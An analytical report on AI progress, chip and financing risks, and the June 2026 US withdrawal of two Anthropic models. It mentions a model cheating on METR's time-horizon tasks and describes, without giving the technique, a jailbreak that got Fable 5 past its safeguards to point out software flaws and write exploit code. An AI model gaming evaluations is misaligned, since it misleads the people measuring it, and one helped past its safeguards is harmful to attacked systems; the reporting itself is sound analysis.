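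Any single estimate of a model's time horizon is very uncertain. Understanding AI points out that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. The main cause was a lack of hard tasks, since only 5 of the 228 in the older set took people 16 hours or more. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11 hours if METR counted its cheating as failure, 71 if it left those runs out, and over 270 if it counted them as successes. METR endorsed none of these numbers. Even the lowest is nearly five times GPT-5's horizon, so models did improve, but how fast is uncertain.

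### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Many of them take experts hours or days to solve. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

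Unlike benchmark questions, open problems have no known answers that could leak into training data. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that in August 2026 OpenAI announced new results on ten open mathematics problems and said that finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices it charged for an earlier model.

In December the LessWrong author djbinder published a broader count, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). Of the 100 open problems that papers mention most, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in the previous six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the highest total for a single year was four. Mentions measure fame, which is only loosely related to difficulty. Counts can also mislead when an old solution comes to light. According to Quanta Magazine (2026),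 this happened with some of the 111 Paul Erdős problems that a website marked as solved between January 2024 and August 2025. But neither flaw could plausibly explain an increase this large.

At least in mathematics, these results refute Newport's expectation that refining models would bring no more large leaps. They also rule out the crudest version of Marcus's argument, since a model cannot copy a proof that nobody has written. The AI results were not mostly counterexamples, which a fast search might turn up. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Marcus could still reply that mathematics suits hybrids unusually well, because a program can check a proof.

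### Work without an answer key

Models do worse when no program can check the result. In METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), is that reward-based training is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

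In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

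Epoch is a single employer with demanding and rather unusual work, so its result does not show how models would do in an insurance office. But the people who graded the work knew what they needed it for, a strength most benchmarks lack. The 17-point difference between two models with nearly equal benchmark scores suggests that a benchmark index is an unreliable guide to usefulness.

Using figures from the company's own research staff, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A Russian account of the figures, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких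 исследовательских задач* (2026), notes that staff may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved.

The technology writer Ramez Naam considers such figures much more informative than benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap was predictable, because METR times programmers with general skills, and someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied.

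He makes a strong case that benchmark horizons exaggerate what a company can safely hand over today. The case for slow growth depends more on the success rate required. In October, OpenAI's agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they did in March on tasks half as long, so at that lower level of reliability, the length of task they could manage more than doubled in seven months. An agent that succeeds only a third of the time is still useful if someone can spot its failures quickly, but not if checking its work takes as long as doing the job.

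### AI's effect on its own progress

Progress might speed up if AI took over improving AI. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up from this, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the help is recent or has mostly gone into maintaining the existing pace.

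METR, by contrast, estimated after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research, but Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump followed by progress at the old pace, and that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

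A smaller METR experiment suggests why AI may help with much of the routine work yet add little to the research. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and each further 1% of speed takes them about $2,500 worth of work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR gave AI agents up to $10,000 a run to improve on the volunteers' highly tuned method. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real gains. At that budget, even the newer agents were poor value.

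DeepMind's report is evidence against an explosion in the pace of progress, but not of a stall. The index keeps rising steadily, so the field is still advancing, mostly through human ideas and more computing power.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

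In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, modelled the effect of the training delay. Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about one day for every two weeks of delay. A short pause in one activity probably has so little effect because researchers can use the time to improve the methods for the next run, and because other companies carry on.

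The estimate comes from a model of AI development, and nobody will be able to observe what would have happened without the delay. The events of late 2024 are better evidence that progress can continue despite an interruption, because pre-training did disappoint and developers found gains elsewhere. In both cases, companies kept their staff, their chips and their freedom to do other research, so neither shows what would happen if many companies lost one of these at once.

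### What would count as a stall now

The shortage of text has held up worst among the reasons sceptics gave for expecting a stall. It may have slowed pre-training for a while, but it did not hold back AI as a whole. Newport's account of post-training failed in mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can check the answers, but it remains plausible for work that depends on judgement. Marcus's argument about unusual cases also still has some support, since Epoch's staff saw models fall back on familiar ideas. Optimists have a poor record too. The fast scenario in *AI 2027* had agents completing months-long software tasks by now.

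A future stall would have to show up on tests where scores can still rise, and FrontierMath's Tier 4 has little room left. One candidate is Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks and has been rising by about 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version has risen at a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT. Among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points has accompanied each doubling of the 80% time horizon, so 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling roughly every four months. If the best models of all the leading companies gained fewer than five points over a full year, that would be a marked and lasting slowdown. If computing power had kept growing throughout that year, the likely cause would be the methods.

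The count would have to include unreleased models, because public releases could slow while the laboratories advanced as fast as before. Anthropic, for example, has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Work that requires judgement would need a separate test, because progress there could stall while progress in mathematics stayed fast. If Epoch repeated its hand-graded tasks on the next two generations of models and the best average stayed near 82%, Marcus would have good evidence of a wall in that kind of work.

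## The chips and money on which AI progress depends

When gains from pre-training fell short of expectations in late 2024, AI developers still had chips to experiment with and investors willing to pay for more. Either the chip supply or the money could run out. Nearly every advanced AI chip passes through a few factories in East Asia, and by mid-2026 the largest buyers were on course to spend more on equipment than their businesses bring in.

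### From lithography machine to data centre

Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon onto which lithography machines project circuit patterns. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains, only ASML in the Netherlands makes machines that print with it. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts. ASML sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026 for about $270 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter* (2026). The company expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028.

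China's attempt to build its own EUV machine is the best guide to how long a replacement would take. In *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, Jacobs recounts Reuters' finding that engineers in Shenzhen, some of them formerly at ASML, completed a prototype in early 2025. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The official target for making one is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. In October 2026, a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source that is still three to five years from mass production, as Li reported in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026).

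Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in South Korea, thinks China is unlikely to have an EUV lithography machine fit for high-volume manufacturing within a decade. He points out in The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* that Nikon and Canon, which long dominated lithography, never mastered EUV. He may be underestimating China, since ASML's chief executive had expected it to need many years just to build its prototype.

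If ASML stopped deliveries, chipmakers could keep making chips with the machines they own, but they could not equip new factories. Existing production would suffer later, as machines broke down without ASML's parts and engineers.

TSMC in Taiwan uses EUV machines to make logic dies, the parts of a chip that do the calculating. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC controls about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. TSMC makes nearly all AI chips, whether Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD designed them. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories, but a designer has to adapt a chip to the new manufacturer's process before switching. Even TSMC takes years to get a new factory running. It announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. The main separate supply chain is Huawei's, which supplied about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

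An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the logic die at high speed. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. TSMC then mounts memory and logic side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. They could therefore get more logic dies by outbidding phone makers, but getting more memory or packaging required new production lines.

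Existing suppliers can sometimes add those lines quickly. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. That growth is weak evidence of how long a newcomer would need.

Most finished AI chips go to the data centres of a few large buyers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers, held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A customer who loses access to one of them can rent from another if it has spare capacity.

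### The memory shortage and the Strait of Hormuz

As packaging became easier to get in 2025, memory became scarce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had effectively sold out and that the shortage is expected to last through 2027. Customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines. Demand for AI chips also raised memory prices for makers of phones, cars and game consoles. Samsung shipped about seven million HBM stacks to Chinese buyers in December 2024 alone, before new American export controls all but closed the Chinese market.

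The shock of 2026 threatened production itself. War between Iran and the United States and Israel blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers carry much of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy and had only 11 days of gas in reserve. Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week* reported that Taiwan had secured fuel until mid-May, although its headline said the blockade was days away from crippling the country's chip industry.

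Chipmakers also need helium, which reacts with almost nothing and carries heat away from wafers during production. Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026). By July 2026 the United States had become the leading supplier to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026). The switch replaced one dominant supplier with another, a risk Wang described in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (2026). In November about 30% of the world's supply was still cut off, and Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) noted that other unreactive gases would cost far more.

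The disruption thus changed where chipmakers bought their gas, but it did not visibly reduce the output of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the second quarter's shipments. TSMC makes a logic die roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, so it made most of these chips' dies between mid-March and mid-June. The war had begun by then, so the shipments are a reasonable test of the disruption's effect.

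Stockpiles of helium may have helped, and less profitable chips may have fared worse. A Bloomberg analyst had predicted in March that chipmakers short of helium would prioritize AI chips.

### Capital spending and debt

Estimates of the spending depend on which companies they include. The March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, with Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gave a forecast that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft would together spend $600 billion that year. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection of about $764 billion for those four companies and Oracle. Epoch AI puts total AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

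The largest companies used to pay for most of this out of profits. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that the five hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They have to cover any gap from savings, new shares or debt. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that hyperscalers will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than twice last year's amount. Their debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion.

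Many of those commitments do not appear as debt in the hyperscalers' accounts. Typically, a company set up for a single project borrows money to build a data centre, and a hyperscaler agrees to lease the building or guarantees part of the loan. The hyperscaler still owes the rent if demand for AI disappoints.

Suppliers also fund their customers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker can report $10 billion in sales even though no outside customer has paid for anything yet. The deal may turn out well if the developer later earns enough from its users, but if it does not, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

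Some companies that supply the AI industry also invest in AI developers. OpenAI announced early in 2026 that it had raised $110 billion, partly from Amazon and Nvidia, which also sell it computing power and chips. ASML owns a stake in the French developer Mistral, and a rise in the stake's value accounted for about a tenth of ASML's third-quarter profit.

### The Bank of England's warning and the case for real revenue

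In November 2026 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that trouble in one market was becoming more likely to spread to others. Its July report had found that a sharp fall in AI shares could reduce British economic output by as much as 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). Reporter.gr's *Η βρετανική οικονομία κινδυνεύει με ύφεση* adds that almost half the damage would come from turmoil in bond markets and about 36% from the fall in shares. The International Monetary Fund had estimated in January that a moderate fall in AI shares, together with tighter credit and weaker productivity, would lower global growth by about 0.4 percentage points.

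Share prices have since had two smaller falls. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see 'sharper correction', Bank of England warns* reported that the Bank found no spillover into core markets after AI shares fell in July. In one week of November, companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in value before partly recovering, and the effect on other markets was again limited. Investors were still willing to lend to AI companies after both falls, so neither shows what would happen if they refused.

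People who doubt that AI is a bubble usually point out that AI companies have real and growing revenue. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said its annualised revenue was over $20 billion for 2025, about three times that for 2024. The Bank of England itself attributed part of the rise in share prices to good earnings. The equipment is also in use. According to Patel, Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, was worth more in March 2026 than three years earlier, which would be very surprising if there were too many chips.

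This reply shows that people want the product, but it is harder to say whether revenue will grow fast enough. Epoch AI thinks an AI chip probably lasts three to six years. If $1 trillion of equipment lasted that long, it would have to earn between about $170 billion and $330 billion a year, after running costs, to recover its price. Buildings last longer than chips, which lowers the figure, but each additional year of spending raises it. OpenAI is only one of many users of this equipment, and some of the income will come from better advertising and search rather than chatbots.

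Satariano, Mozur and colleagues recall in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the railway boom, electrification and the dot-com boom all led to downturns in which companies that had overspent went out of business. The technologies were useful, but they still ruined investors because their builders had borrowed on the assumption that customers would arrive sooner, or pay more, than they did.

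### Two years without new chips

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs that growth has since slowed further, but they are too weak to distinguish from chance and may reflect the wait for Nvidia's next chips.

When sales grow this fast, most of the world's computing power is new. If total computing power has also grown 2.5-fold a year, the total two years ago was 1/2.5², or 16%, of today's, and the other 84% has been added since.

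Now suppose that investment stops and nobody buys a new AI chip for two years. How much computing power is left depends on how long chips last. If sales had been growing g-fold a year and every chip runs for exactly L years, the share of today's computing power that survives is:

(1 − g^−(L−2)) / (1 − g^−L)

The denominator represents the chips running today, and the numerator represents those new enough to still be running two years later. With g at 2.5, the share is 64% if chips last three years and 98% if they last six. The higher figure is probably more accurate, because owners often retire working chips to make room for better ones, which would no longer be available.

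Without the stop, computing power would have grown to 6.25 times today's level. The world would therefore have about a tenth to a sixth of the computing power it would otherwise have had, but nearly as much as it has now.

A complete stop is also far worse than most crashes. If buyers kept adding as much computing power each quarter as they did in the latest one, and no chips were retired, the world's total would grow to about 2.6 times today's level in two years. If a crash halved chip sales, the total would still grow to about 1.8 times today's level.

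Even a mild slowdown would affect developers of new models. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. With a fixed stock of chips, developers could sustain that growth only by taking computing power from paying customers or from other companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other leading developers do not use most of the world's AI computing power, so they could rent more of it, but they would need money to do so when investors had become wary. Better methods might still bring some progress.

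### What a crash would close

People who argue about an AI bubble often overlook the difference between building a new model and running an existing one. A trained model is a large file of numbers, and the money to make it has already been spent. Running it takes chips, electricity and staff. A company whose customers cover those costs has good reason to keep the service going, even if it will never earn enough to repay the people who financed the training. If the company goes bankrupt, its creditors will usually get more by selling the model and the data centres to someone who will run them than by switching them off.

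Anyone with suitable chips can also run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the file. In June, the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If one developer failed, many users could therefore switch to a slightly weaker model, though they would have to connect it to their software and check its answers.

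Some services would still probably close. The most exposed are those that earn less than they cost to run, such as free chatbots with too little advertising, or flat-rate subscriptions whose heaviest users consume far more than they pay for. Start-ups that resell another company's model at a loss while they look for customers would fail when their investors stopped funding them. A large company might also drop a specialised product with few users, even if those users had built their work around it. Models that stayed in service would slowly go out of date unless somebody paid to train them further.

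After a crash, AI prices could rise or fall. Bankrupt owners might sell computing power cheaply, as telecommunications companies did with optical fibre after the dot-com crash, but subscriptions that investors had subsidised would become more expensive. Prices may rise even without a crash, because demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, according to Epoch AI.

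### Wooldridge's warning

Customers might also lose trust in AI and abandon it. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, told the Guardian in February 2026 that commercial pressure was pushing companies to release AI tools before anyone fully understood their flaws. He feared an equivalent of the Hindenburg, the German airship that caught fire in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36 people and ending public interest in airships. Such a disaster might be a deadly software update for self-driving cars, an AI-powered hack that grounded airlines around the world, or the collapse of a major company after an AI system's mistake.

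Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, raised a milder version of this concern in November, when he included a loss of public trust among the risks to AI investment, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Satariano and colleagues describe protests in the United States against data centres over electricity prices, water and the environment. Such protests can delay construction even without a disaster.

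The airship is a doubtful comparison, though, because it had one main use, and travellers could switch to ocean liners and, within a few years, aeroplanes. AI has many uses, and a fatal accident with a self-driving car would give a programmer little reason to stop using a coding tool. Chip orders kept rising when AI models broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, although those break-ins caused no deaths.

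Nuclear power may be a better guide, since a country that loses confidence in it can stop building reactors, stop running them, or both. American utilities ordered no new reactors for almost three decades after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, but they kept running most of their existing ones. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months. It maintained its electricity supply by burning more imported gas, oil and coal in existing power stations.

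## The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

A government can cut off access to a finished model in an evening, whereas a shortage of chips or money would slow AI over months or years. On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

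The two products ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems against attack.

### From release to return

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government several times that Fable 5 was coming and had heard no objection. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and its supplier of computing power, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning.

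Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that officials called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a national security threat without explaining it. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. aicentral's *Grounded* reports that the models were unavailable by 10 p.m., and that programs that called them received an error message pointing to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

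The letter required a government licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times (2026) reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

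The Commerce Department eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June it dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an approved list and for Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for three days before losing access for about eighteen.

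In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on rules for releasing its models, and report malicious use (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Commerce Department may reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that neither side has disclosed the exact terms of those commitments.

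### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls require companies to get a licence before they send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. When a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, American law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without first consulting the public. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

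The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation about items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, found no precedent for using that regulation against every foreigner. The department had also never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology.

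The hardest step to defend was treating the use of a model as an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. The department had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

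The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. This does transfer some of the original model's abilities. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which it can run. An expert can laboriously work back from object code to source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

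Rozenshtein thinks the government could also argue that an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon was itself controlled technology. That argument would justify blocking such answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not stop those answers.

On 18 June, four members of Congress wrote to the department to ask what evidence it had and whether it had tested other companies' models by the same standard. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). A customer of Anthropic sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, before the arguments had been seriously tested.

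### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government's stated concern was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. Amazon's researchers had induced Fable 5 to point out several security flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Officials also reportedly suspected that a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that it was unclear what evidence they had, and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

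Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws minor and already known. The company later reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow ones would stop almost all new releases.

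Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named models on which others could check its results. The government published no evidence of its own. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day.

Officials had a better argument about the abilities that the safeguards restrict. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The company also expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of these abilities. Anyone who takes both statements seriously has reason to worry about a small breach. But that reason already existed on 9 June, when the government let the release go ahead.

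To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

### What users lost

Few people can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, although Anthropic described it as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, kept running. Developers who had been trying out Fable 5 went back to Opus or to GPT-5.5, which The Next Web called a significant step down for heavy coding. A hospital that used Opus 4.8 on 8 June could still use it on 13 June, although a British member of parliament complained that hospitals had lost access.

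Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, made the strongest claim of harm. It is an American company whose software developers work in Canada, and most of its operations rely on Anthropic's technology. Business Today (2026) quotes its complaint that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could never regain the competitive ground it was losing. But its competitors had also lost Fable 5, so unless they had a better alternative, the withdrawal delayed Legion's plans more than it weakened its competitive position.

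The organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend networks probably lost more, since no rival model was as good at finding flaws. But they had been using an earlier Mythos model since April, and Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models.

Later spending suggests that most businesses could manage without Fable 5. The payments company Ramp tracks what 70,000 businesses spend on AI. In its July figures, reproduced by Willison, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of their spending on Anthropic's models, more than any other model. Gizmodo put Fable 5's share at 11%. Its price seems to be the main reason its share was low, though some customers may also have hesitated to build on a model that had just been withdrawn.

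By the removal test, this was a mild trial, because the product was new and customers still had the one they had used the week before. It showed how quickly supply can stop, and that customers can lose a service because of a dispute they have no part in. We cannot infer from it what would happen if a government withdrew every Claude model, or every American model, from firms that had rebuilt their work around them. Studies of outages in tools that people have used for months come closer to that case.

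### European models, contracts or several suppliers

European politicians worried less about losing Fable 5 than about the American power to cut off access, which many called a "kill switch". Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the European Union gets more than four-fifths of its technology and 70% of its cloud capacity from abroad.

Foreign customers had reason to expect that Washington might use export controls again. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on AI, has said the government would probably impose them on another company that did not cooperate. Ten days before the order to Anthropic, the president had set up a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open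 Questions* that the administration had still not published the system's rules by mid-October. Foreign customers therefore could not know which models the rules covered.

The European Commission responded cautiously. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, and that the episode was another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty, meaning its ability to use important technology without another government's permission. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) stated more bluntly that the kill switch was no longer a hypothesis. It recommended that Europe build its own frontier models, secure computing power for them, attract engineers from abroad and create enough European demand to keep the developers in business.

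Several researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* agreed. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", after the aircraft maker that European countries built up together to compete with American firms. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought that Europe could not match models like Fable 5 however much it spent. He suggested that Europe secure access through contracts tied to data centre investments and backed by credible trade threats.

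The two camps disagree mainly about what Europe could build, and here Röttger has a point. France's Mistral, the EU's best-known developer, has fallen far behind over the past two years, according to Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, and Europe lacks large data centres and the electricity to run them. A law the Commission proposed nine days before the withdrawal aims to triple data-centre capacity, but over five to seven years. European models would also need chips from the same few foreign suppliers.

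Röttger's remedy also has a weakness, because a contract cannot make an American company break American law. On 13 June, a European customer with guaranteed access to Fable 5 would have had, at best, a claim for compensation. The remedy would therefore depend mainly on the threats over trade, which would have to deter a White House that believed, or said it believed, that it was dealing with an emergency.

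Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford doubts that Europe needs to match the leaders. If the best models are only a few percentage points better, she told Nolan, closing the gap may not be worth the cost. She prefers smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries. How much this would protect anyone depends on the task, because a few points matter little for summarising letters but perhaps a lot for finding a security flaw before an attacker does.

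Francesca Musiani of France's National Centre for Scientific Research says in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most European businesses still put performance and productivity ahead of sovereignty. The software company SAP wrote in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable". Siemens and Renault keep their American suppliers but also use European and Chinese models. This protects them from an order by any one government, provided they have tested the alternatives on the work they would need them for.

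### Open-weight models as a fallback

Some of the Chinese models are open-weight, which offers further protection because no government can recall a copy a company already has. Within a day of the American order, the Chinese developer Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, and its rival Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code, both with open weights. In *Investor and Informant*, aicentral recounts that Zhipu presented the ban as proof that foreign customers could not rely on American models.

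The quality of this fallback depends on the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones. On 3 December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the gap at about three months, comparing benchmark scores for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro with those of the best closed models on sale. A firm that lost every closed model that day would fall back to roughly what it could have bought in early September. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in October, so users of a model like Mythos 5 would fall back further than most.

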